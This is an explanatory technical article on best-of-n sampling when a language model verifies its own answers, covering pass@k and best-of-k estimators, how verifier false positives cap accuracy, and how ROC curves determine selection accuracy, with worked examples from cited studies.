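# Plateaus and declines in best-of-n accuracy when a language model verifies its own samples

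## Sampling many answers and letting the model pick one

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same question n times, a *verifier* scores the answers, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This can help because a language model draws each piece of text at random from probabilities it computes, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The verifier may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should), a reward model (a separate model trained to grade answers), another language model, or the model that wrote the answers. When a model scores its own answers without being shown the correct one, this is called *self-verification*. It is the easiest option to set up because it needs no tests and no second model.

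### One question, two hundred answers

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested self-verification with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. One of their problems, from an American school mathematics competition called the AIME, is to find the number of triples of nonnegative integers (a, b, c) that satisfy a + b + c = 300 and a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000. The answer is 601.

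The model wrote 200 solutions. One gave the answer 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, which is what a solver gets by finding only a = b = c = 100. The same model then checked the solutions, up to 50 times each. In each check it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched that for errors, and gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. A solution's score was the share of "correct" verdicts. The procedure returned 601 because that solution scored highest, at 0.98. The next-best answer, 6, scored 0.76, and no solution with the answer 1 scored above 0.36.

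The basic vocabulary is easiest to see if the scores become plain acceptances and rejections. Zhao and colleagues list one score per final answer. Suppose every solution carries the score of its final answer, and that 0.5 or more counts as acceptance:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 25 | 174 | 199 |

The accuracy of a single sample, *pass@1* or p, is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. *Pass@k*, also called *coverage*, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The *true positive rate* t is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. It is 100% in the table, but a rate based on one answer tells us very little. The *false positive rate* f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, 25 out of 199 or about 13%. *Precision*, P, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 1 in 26 or under 4%. Precision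 is this low even though the verifier rejects 87% of the wrong answers, because there are 199 wrong answers for every correct one.

The *verifier gain* is precision minus pass@1, about 3 percentage points in the table. The *headroom* is pass@n minus pass@1, the gain that a perfect choice among n samples would bring. It is 99.5 points for these 200 samples.

*Rejection sampling* uses the verifier differently from best-of-n: the model produces answers one at a time and stops at the first that the verifier accepts. With the threshold at 0.5 it would stop after about eight draws on average and be right less than 4% of the time. Best-of-200 got the question right from the same answers and the same scores, because it used the difference between 0.98 and 0.52, which the threshold throws away. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would fix this question, at a price of some 200 draws. (Plotting t against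 f as the threshold moves gives the verifier's *ROC curve*.)

One correct answer out of 200 is an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,080 answers to 54 hard questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With their main prompt, the model accepted 86% of correct answers and 17% of wrong ones. The paper reverses the usual error labels, so its "false positive" is a correct answer marked wrong.

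The usual baseline is *majority voting*, which needs no verifier and returns the most common final answer. In the AIME example, that is the wrong answer, 1. Majority voting works only where final answers can be matched with one another, and its accuracy can stop improving early. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that it stayed near 43% on MATH with samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while coverage reached 98%.

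### Asking a model about its own answer

The way of asking determines what kind of score comes back, and in particular how often two answers get the same one.

The simplest way to have a model verify an answer is to ask it for a yes/no verdict, usually after some reasoning. A variant that takes less compute skips the reasoning and uses the model's probabilities directly. In *P(True)*, from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the prompt contains the question, a proposed answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea with the words "Correct" and "Incorrect", but divided the probability of "Correct" by the sum of the two to exclude any probability assigned to other words. This gives a continuous score from one word of output, but the score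 isn't always informative. In the 2022 experiments, P(True) was close to 50% for typical samples when the prompt held no worked examples. Showing the model five of its own samples for the same question helped a good deal on short-answer tasks, and less on code and longer mathematics.

A third option is for the model to reason in writing and then give a grade from 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. However, models give top grades too readily. When Song and colleagues had models grade their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common grade was 10 for every model whose grades they plotted. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another case of self-verification, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 16 programs for one problem, 4 of them correct, and gave 12 of the 16 a 10. At least eight wrong programs therefore shared the top grade, and the one selected was too slow to pass.

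A longer grading scale also helps less than its length suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three language models grade responses written by other models. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, mostly multiples of five. By the paper's measure, the scale was equivalent to one with 7 to 12 equally used levels.

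Averaging repeated verdicts can give finer scores, as in the AIME example, where 50 verdicts per solution allow 51 different averages. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the full procedure produces about 130 million tokens (word pieces) of output per question, which cost roughly $650 at the time. Discarding weak solutions after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200. Finer scores can also come from averaging all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that, for language models as judges, this mean beat the single most likely grade, and that ties explained most of the difference.

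Finally, the model can compare answers in pairs. Song and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among a model's own answers. Singh and colleagues asked for a grade on each of the two answers side by side and gave lopsided wins more weight than narrow ones. *Mid-Harness* (2026) counts eight calls to grade eight candidates singly and 28 to compare every pair. The order of the answers can also affect the choice. Gondara and colleagues ran a tournament that always put the first-listed response in the first position, and one judge chose that response in 67.5% of four-way contests. A judge indifferent to position would choose it in about 25%.

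Verifiers often give several answers the same top score. With about four responses per prompt, Gondara and colleagues found a tie for the top score in 77–78% of prompts under a yes/no verdict and in 40–47% under the 0 to 100 scale. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, reports that coarse grades from a language-model judge tied in 67% of pairs. The common remedy is to pick at random among the tied answers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which used separate judge models for scoring, picked the tied answer that was generated first. For independent samples, this is as accurate on average as a random pick. Zhao and colleagues instead had the model compare the three best-scoring solutions in pairs, 100 times per pair, when their scores were within 5% of one another and their final answers disagreed. Without a further comparison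 of this kind, a verifier that gives all n answers the same score yields an expected accuracy equal to pass@1, despite using n times the compute to generate answers.

A yes/no verifier may reject every answer. A rejection sampler then keeps drawing, but with a fixed budget it needs a rule for when the budget runs out. Iyengar analyses a selector that picks at random among the accepted answers and abstains when there are none, and counts an abstention as a failure. With a single sample, this selector succeeds only if the answer is correct and the verifier accepts it, so its accuracy starts at t times p, below pass@1. Part of its early rise therefore comes only from giving the verifier more chances to accept an answer. A selector that always returns the top-scoring answer starts exactly at pass@1.

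### Estimating the two curves

To measure coverage at k = 64 one could draw 64 answers, see whether any is correct, and repeat the exercise many times. That is slow and noisy. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. Draw a fixed pool of N answers per question, with N at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c. Then

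$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k answers from the pool that contain no correct answer. If the pool holds fewer than k wrong answers, no such group exists, so the fraction is 0 and the estimate is 1. Chen and colleagues used pools of 200. Zhou (2026) used the same formula with pools of 256 in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*.

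Estimating p as c/N and computing 1 − (1 − p)^k avoids the binomials, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. For the AIME question, with one correct answer in 200 and k = 100, this shortcut gives 39%. The right estimate is 50%, because half of all groups of 100 include the correct answer.

A worse mistake is to average p over questions before applying the coverage formula, instead of applying the formula to each question and then averaging the results. Iyengar puts the average solve rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH at 27%. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would reach 96% coverage. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

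Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, worked out the matching estimator for best-of-k. Their verifier was a separately trained model, but the formula suits any verifier that scores answers one at a time. Sort the N answers from highest to lowest score, number them from i = 0, and let α_i be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{i=0}^{N-k} \alpha_i\,\frac{\binom{N-1-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

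Answer i is picked exactly when it is in the group and the other k − 1 members all come from the N − i − 1 answers ranked below it. The upper binomial counts those groups, and multiplying by α_i keeps only those where the pick is correct. At k = 1, every answer gets equal weight, so the result is pass@1.

The paper's example has ten answers, with correctness 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 from highest score to lowest. For k = 4, the correct answers score highest in 84, 35, 20, 4 and 0 of the 210 possible groups, a total of 143, or 68%. Pass@1 for the same pool is 50%, and pass@4 is 98%, since only 5 of the 210 groups are all wrong. The verifier is clearly useful, but it often picks a wrong answer when the group contains a correct one. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal, but in the example a wrong and a correct answer both score 0.2. Splitting that tie at random moves the estimate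 to just under 70%. With yes/no verdicts, nearly all answers tie, so an arbitrary sort order could distort the estimate much more, and the estimator has to average over the tied answers.

Both estimates get noisier as k approaches N. At k = N there is only one possible group, so each question contributes either 0 or 1. That is a reason to draw a pool much larger than the largest k of interest, as Hosseini and colleagues did when they reported best-of-64 from 128 answers.

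Computing either formula also requires the answer key, to count c or fill in the α's. Running best-of-n requires only a verifier, so anyone can do it on a question whose answer nobody knows. No equivalent procedure achieves coverage without the key. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests choose the best of k samples, and someone using a code-completion tool has no oracle. The gap between choosing with and without an oracle was already large in 2021. A fine-tuned Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among 100 samples, and 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was chosen instead.

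Asking the model to judge its answers can work better than ranking them by how probable their text was, but the gain varies widely. On the 15 AIME questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 1 right with a single sample and 8 with self-verified best-of-200, while coverage was 11. On a set of spatial puzzles, self-verification reached 47% accuracy, while coverage was 96%. More checking does not necessarily close the gap between accuracy and coverage. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B compared its own programming solutions with one another, and its accuracy levelled off as the checking budget grew, whatever the size of the pool.

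Changing only the scores could separate the two curves on the AIME question. Best-of-k and pass@k both equal k/200 there because 601 had the top score. If the eleven solutions ending in 6 had outscored it, pass@k would be unchanged, but best-of-k would peak at about 3% near k = 16 and fall to zero by k = 190.

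## How wrongly accepted answers cap accuracy

When a verifier only accepts or rejects each sample, three numbers determine the best-of-n curve for a question: the chance p that a single sample is correct, the verifier's true positive rate t and its false positive rate f. If f is above zero, accuracy levels off below 100% as n grows.

### The accept-or-reject formula

Suppose the model draws its n answers independently and the verifier judges each one once. The probability that the verifier accepts a given answer is

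$$s = tp + f(1-p)$$

The first term covers correct answers and the second covers wrong ones. Precision is therefore P = tp/s.

All accepted answers tie for the top score, so the selector picks one of them at random. If there is at least one, the pick is correct with probability P, however many there are. With probability (1 − s)^n the verifier rejects everything. The selector then picks at random from the rejects, and a rejected answer is correct with probability (1 − t)p/(1 − s). Adding the two cases gives

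$$A_n = P\left[1-(1-s)^n\right] + (1-t)p\,(1-s)^{n-1}$$

Since (1 − t)p equals p − sP, this simplifies to

$$A_n = P + (p-P)(1-s)^{n-1}$$

At n = 1, accuracy is p. As n grows, the last factor shrinks toward zero and accuracy approaches P. Extra samples raise the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, but not the chance that an accepted answer is correct.

A question with p = 0.2 and a fairly good verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) gives s = 0.26 and P = 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The table compares this question with a much harder one (p = 0.01) under the same verifier.

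| n | pass@n, p = 0.2 | best-of-n, p = 0.2 | pass@n, p = 0.01 | best-of-n, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

On the harder question, 400 samples almost always include a correct answer, but the selector returns a wrong one 11 times out of 12.

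The selector that abstains when the verifier rejects everything has a simpler curve. Iyengar proves that its accuracy is

$$S_n = P\left[1-(1-s)^n\right]$$

This curve has the same ceiling as the other. On the easier question, it starts at 0.18 instead of 0.20 and is within one percentage point of the other curve by n = 5. The lower start can matter in practice. In Iyengar's data from SWE-Bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, a coding agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt. Filtering that attempt through a separate language-model verifier lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

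Rejection sampling with no limit on draws has accuracy P from the outset and needs 1/s draws on average, about four for the easier question and nine for the harder one.

The verifier gain, P minus p, is the whole distance that the curve can travel. Written out, it is

$$P - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}$$

A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often adds nothing, since t − f is zero. The gain also approaches zero when p is near 1, because there is little left to improve, and when p is near 0, because accepted wrong answers far outnumber accepted correct ones. For t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the gain peaks at 50 percentage points, on questions where p = 0.25. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this gain by drawing 64 answers per problem, keeping those that a language-model judge accepted, and subtracting the original accuracy from the accuracy of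 the accepted answers.

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer (f = 0), P is 1 and there is no ceiling on accuracy. This holds even if the verifier rejects most correct answers, which only makes the search longer. Once f is above zero, accuracy has a ceiling that more samples cannot raise.

How quickly accuracy levels off depends on s. Each extra sample multiplies the gap between accuracy and its ceiling by 1 − s, while the gap between coverage and 100% shrinks more slowly, by a factor of 1 − p. On a hard question, nearly everything the verifier accepts is wrong, so s is close to f and accuracy plateaus after a few times 1/f samples, regardless of how rare correct answers are. In the table, best-of-n accuracy on the harder question is within one point of its ceiling at n = 20, when coverage is only 0.18.

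A benchmark score averages many such curves, so its ceiling is the average of P over questions. As with coverage, averaging p first gives the wrong figure. For a benchmark of the two questions in the table, the ceiling is 39%, but calculating it from the average p of 0.105 gives 51%.

Averaging over questions also changes the shape of the curve. Iyengar shows that the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks exponentially if f is above some fixed minimum on every question. If f is close to zero on many questions, the guarantee is much weaker, and the average may keep rising slowly for a long time. The public tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, fit this pattern, with an f of zero on most problems and a high f on a few. The ceiling is hard to see when n is small, because with n answers the abstaining selector loses at most n times the average f compared with a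 verifier that has the same t and never accepts a wrong answer. With an average f of 0.1%, the loss for ten samples is at most one percentage point.

### Hard questions and late answers

The effect of difficulty is easiest to see in odds. Dividing the share of accepted answers that are correct by the share that are wrong gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by t/f, where t is the share of correct answers it accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, t is 0.9 and f is 0.1, so the odds increase ninefold. Most accepted answers are then correct on an easier question, where the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, but most are still wrong on a harder one, where the odds rise from 1 to 99 to only 1 to 11. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct with t at 0.9, f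 can be at most 2.5% on the easier question and about 0.1% on the harder one.

In practice t, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers, is also lower on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge their own and one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and gave a yes/no verdict. They ranked the problems by how often the 15 models solved them. The easier the problem, the more often the judges accepted correct answers, but the rate at which they rejected wrong answers followed no clear trend. On hard questions, therefore, fewer answers are correct and the verifier rejects a larger share of the correct ones.

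Differences in difficulty between questions also explain why answers accepted only after many attempts are less likely to be correct. On any one question, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it comes early or late. But most easy questions yield an accepted answer within a few attempts, so the questions that still have none are mainly hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

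Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, built a small model of this process with parameters set to match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks that uses unit tests as the verifier. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, on easy and hard tasks alike. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. This share rises to 42% for programs first accepted on the second attempt and 58% for the third, then approaches 63%. It rises because hard tasks make up more of the unsolved tasks after each attempt, while the false positive rate stays the same.

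*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a question of unknown difficulty, assuming that every value of p is equally likely beforehand, that f is fixed and that the verifier accepts all correct answers. If exactly one of N attempts passes, the expected probability that it is a false positive rises strictly with N. A verifier with f = 10% would pass about one answer in ten even if the model could not solve the problem, so a single pass in ten attempts is little evidence that the answer is correct.

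Rao and colleagues also measured the effect by having Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem. A program accepted the solutions whose final answer matched the answer key. They then grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both accepted and rejected solutions. Three mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from.

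| Attempts needed | Judged false by human graders | By DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | By Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The human graders assessed 100 solutions per group, so the increase from 28% to 35% could be due to chance, but the increase from 28% to 49% is too large to be. Both language-model judges graded 1,000 solutions per group and found the same trend, with much lower percentages.

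The verifier in this experiment had the answer key, so most of these false positives are presumably solutions that reach the right final answer through unsound reasoning. Most best-of-n studies would count them as correct. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a model that judges without the key, but the trend is what a fixed rate of wrong acceptances would produce.

### Plateaus with votes, reward models and trained verifiers

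Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the first large demonstration of the gap in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a larger model from the same family, using 128 problems each from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They then compared coverage with three ways of choosing a final answer: taking a majority vote, taking the solution scored highest by a separate reward model, ArmoRM, and taking a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores.

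On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. All three selection methods had levelled off by about 100 samples. Iyengar's figure of about 43% for majority voting comes from a re-analysis of the same samples.

None of these selectors gives yes/no verdicts, so the formula does not describe them directly. Majority vote accuracy is capped at the share of problems on which the correct answer is also the most common one, and drawing more samples does not help when the correct answer is rare. The reward model ranks answers by a graded score, so its limit depends on which answers score highest. Brown and colleagues show how wide the gap between coverage and selection can become, but we can't tell from their results how much of it comes from any particular false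 positive rate.

Iyengar tested the formula more directly by estimating p, t and f from a small pilot and predicting accuracy at larger sample sizes. With a simulated verifier on Brown and colleagues' samples and 32 pilot samples per problem, predictions up to 8,192 samples were off by 1.9 points on average. A power law fitted to the pilot's accuracy predicted continued growth and was off by 7.6 points. The test mostly confirms the algebra, because the simulated verifier had the error rates that the formula assumes.

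Real unit tests are a harder case for the formula. Its average error with them was 2.1 points on CodeContests and 1.7 on HumanEval, compared with 2.8 and 2.1 for the power law. This advantage is small but statistically significant. Forecasts that extrapolated coverage and treated the verifier as perfect were off by 6 to 24 points with real verifiers.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a plateau with a verifier trained for the purpose. On 441 hard geometry problems, going from 8 samples to 16 raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the selected answer only rose from 37.87% to 37.99%. Single samples were right 24.17% of the time, so selection did help, but almost all of the gain came from the first eight samples. Switching to a larger generator raised coverage at 16 samples by another 2.80 points, but raised selected accuracy by only 0.58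 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Coverage itself may be inflated in all these comparisons. On mathematics benchmarks, a solution usually counts as correct if its final answer matches the key, and a model that writes thousands of solutions will sometimes match it by luck. A verifier that rejects a lucky guess is working correctly, but the benchmark counts the rejection as a missed correct answer.

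Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, to check whether the reasoning was valid. It was valid in 96 of them. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 were valid, one was not, and three came from a problem whose answer key was wrong. At least on easy material, most of the rare correct answers came from valid reasoning, and a good enough verifier could have recognised them.

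Solutions with a right answer but flawed reasoning are more common on harder benchmarks. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions to competition problems step by step. These flawed solutions persisted at every sample size, and they inflated coverage more than they inflated best-of-n accuracy with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. On AIME problems, the gap between coverage and best-of-n accuracy was large when only final answers counted and noticeably smaller when the reasoning also had to be sound. Part of the gap between 98% and 41% that Brown and colleagues reported on MATH may therefore be an artefact of scoring. However, lucky guesses would have to be very common to explain most of that gap, and the hand-checked GSM8K solutions give no sign that they are.

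### Unit tests and weak generators

Unit tests are the closest real match to the accept-or-reject model, because a program either passes or fails. Wrong acceptances can also be measured cleanly, because two common programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, have extended versions with many more tests per task. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth.

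A typical wrong acceptance came from a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converted each number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. It failed the extended tests, which included decimals.

Stroebl and colleagues estimated each model's precision, which is the probability P that a program passing the original tests is correct, averaged over tasks. They used at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Models with lower single-sample accuracy had lower precision, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. It was steeper on the tasks with the poorest tests.

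This puts a firm limit on how much resampling can help a weak model. If a strong model's pass@1 is higher than the weak model's precision, the weak model cannot catch up by drawing programs until one passes, even with an unlimited budget. In the worked example, the weak model cannot match any model that is right more than 69% of the time on the first try. Several models in the study were limited in this way relative to GPT-4o. The estimate has a gap because precision can't be computed for a task on which no sample passes. For the weakest model, Command Light, a substantial fraction of tasks had no passing program even after 1,000 samples each.

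"False positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. Stroebl and colleagues use it for 1 − P, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. Iyengar measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and found the opposite trend on HumanEval. Across 17 models, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

A strong model can have higher precision (the share of passing programs that are correct) than a weak model even if its wrong programs pass the tests more often. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. Its precision is 88%. A strong model that is right 90% of the time has a precision of 97%, even if 31% of its wrong programs pass, because it writes few wrong programs.

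In this experiment the tests accepted every correct program, because Stroebl and colleagues excluded tasks where a program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. Other test suites reject some correct programs. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, some of those solutions failed, in some cases because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

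### When a wrong answer carries a cost

So far a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. For software that is often unrealistic, since a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than an honest failure. Give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a value of −c and an abstention a value of 0. For the abstaining selector on a single question, the expected reward is

$$R_n = \left[1-(1-s)^n\right]\left[P - c(1-P)\right]$$

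The second bracket doesn't depend on n, so every extra sample helps if P is above c/(1 + c) and hurts if P is below it, in which case the best number of samples is zero. At c = 4 the threshold is 0.8, so the verifier in the worked example, whose precision is 0.69, would not be worth using on that question.

A curve rises and then falls only when there is a mix of easy and hard questions. In the two-difficulty model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, precision is 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones. With a penalty of c = 1 for each wrongly accepted answer, the first attempt adds 0.45 to the average reward per task and the second adds 0.02. The third lowers it by 0.01, because most of the tasks without an accepted answer by then are hard. The best number of attempts falls to one at c = 4 and to zero at c = 10.

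The measured curves behave similarly. Stroebl and colleagues took 200 programs per HumanEval task from models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, shuffled the programs 1,000 times, and recorded the average reward after each number of attempts. With c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when computation was free. The downturn was sharper for some models than for others. With more attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for Code Llama, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

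In these curves, the reward falls with more samples, but accuracy does not. In the two-difficulty model, the share of tasks that end with a correct program rises from 56% after one attempt towards 72%. The share that end with a wrong program also rises, from 11% towards 28%, as fewer tasks end in abstention.

The same holds for the selector that always returns an answer. When t is greater than f, A_n rises with every added sample, and an average of rising curves also rises. A false positive rate above zero is therefore enough to explain a plateau but not, by itself, a fall in accuracy. A fall requires something else, such as questions on which the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, or graded scores that rank a few wrong answers highest.

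## How the ranking of answers sets the limit

Many verifiers give a graded score instead of a yes or no, which keeps information that an acceptance threshold discards. In Iyengar's data from SWE-Bench Verified, a separate language model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With 16 attempts per issue, choosing the highest-scoring patch resolved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best of three fixed thresholds.

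Graded scores don't always do better. Iyengar also tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call. Accuracy depends on how well the verifier ranks the answers and, with many samples, almost entirely on the top of the ranking.

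### The ROC curve

Take a question that a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a verifier that uses only the grades 10, 8, 5 and 2. Suppose that 100 typical answers get these grades:

| Grade | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share of correct answers with this grade or higher | Share of wrong answers with this grade or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 33% | 10% |
| 8 | 14 | 14 | 80% | 30% |
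| 5 | 6 | 21 | 100% | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 28 | 100% | 100% |

Any grade can serve as the acceptance threshold, and the last two columns give the true and false positive rates at each one. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the ROC curve, T(F). It starts at the origin, where the threshold is so high that nothing passes, and ends at the top right corner, where everything passes. Straight lines join adjacent points, and a verifier can reach any point on a line by accepting answers with the borderline grade only some of the time.

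The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Ties count as half, as in the definition in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026). The 30 correct and 70 wrong answers in the table form 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher grade in 1,484 of them and the two tie in 392, so the AUROC is (1,484 + 196)/2,100, or 0.8. Random scores would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

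A steeper start to the curve also means a more reliable top grade. A third of the correct answers and a tenth of the wrong ones get a 10, so the first segment has a slope of 3.3. Multiplying that slope by the odds before grading, 3 to 7, gives odds of 10 to 7 that an answer with a 10 is correct. This is the odds rule for accepted answers, applied to a single grade.

Each question has its own ROC curve, and pooling answers from many questions can make a verifier look better at ranking answers to a single question than it is. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 over all patches together but 0.75 among patches for the same issue. The verifier gave higher scores on issues that the agent solved more often, which raises the pooled figure but doesn't help choose between patches for the same issue. Landesberg found a larger gap with a language-model judge on 5,000 chat prompts,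 where the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall and 0.27 within a prompt.

### From the curve to best-of-n accuracy

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that p and the ROC curve together determine best-of-n accuracy on a question. If two verifiers have the same curve, they give the same accuracy at every n, however differently they work. The formula is

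$$A_n = 1 - n(1-p)\int_0^1 \psi(F)^{n-1}\,dF$$

where

$$\psi(F) = (1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))$$

Here ψ(F) is the probability that a random answer scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. The rest of the formula adds up the ways a wrong answer can win. Any of the n answers could be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. For a wrong answer drawn at random, the share F of wrong answers that outscore it is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The answer wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(n−1), and the integral averages this over F. With a perfect verifier, T(F) is 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

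At n = 2 the exponent is 1, so the whole curve counts equally. As n grows, ψ(F)^(n−1) becomes negligible except where F is close to zero, because a wrong answer that many others outscore has almost no chance of being selected. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same fact for reward models using score ranks. It averages the share of correct answers at each rank, with about half of the weight on the top 1% of scores at n = 64.

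Both versions depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or stretching the top of the scale, changes nothing.

### Two samples and very many

The gain from a second sample depends only on p and the AUROC. Both answers are correct with probability p². With probability 2p(1 − p) exactly one is correct, and the verifier then picks it with a probability equal to the AUROC. Subtracting p, the accuracy of a single sample, leaves

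$$A_2 - A_1 = p(1-p)(2\cdot\text{AUROC}-1)$$

With p = 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.8, the gain is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 12.6 points. With a perfect verifier, it would be 21 points.

As n grows without bound, accuracy approaches

$$A_\infty = \frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + 1 - p}$$

where T′(0) is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove this for curves with T(0) = 0, which means that no threshold lets through correct answers without also letting through some wrong ones. The limit is the precision of the very highest-scoring answers. For the graded verifier in the table, it is 10/17, or 59%. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, T(0) is above zero and accuracy tends to 100%, since a large enough sample will include one of them.

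*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) found the same division for reward models. Whether a second sample helps depends on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. With many samples, the result depends on whether the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

A verifier can rank answers well at one end of the ranking and badly at the other. On the same question as the graded verifier, a strict yes/no verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones, while a lenient one accepts every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones. A yes/no verifier has an AUROC of (1 + t − f)/2, where t is the fraction of correct answers it accepts and f is the fraction of wrong answers it accepts. Both therefore have an AUROC of 0.8, the same as the graded verifier.

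| n | Strict | Graded | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 4 | 61% | 52% | 50% |
| 8 | 83% | 57% | 52% |
| 16 | 96% | 58% | 52% |
| Limit | 100% | 59% | 52% |

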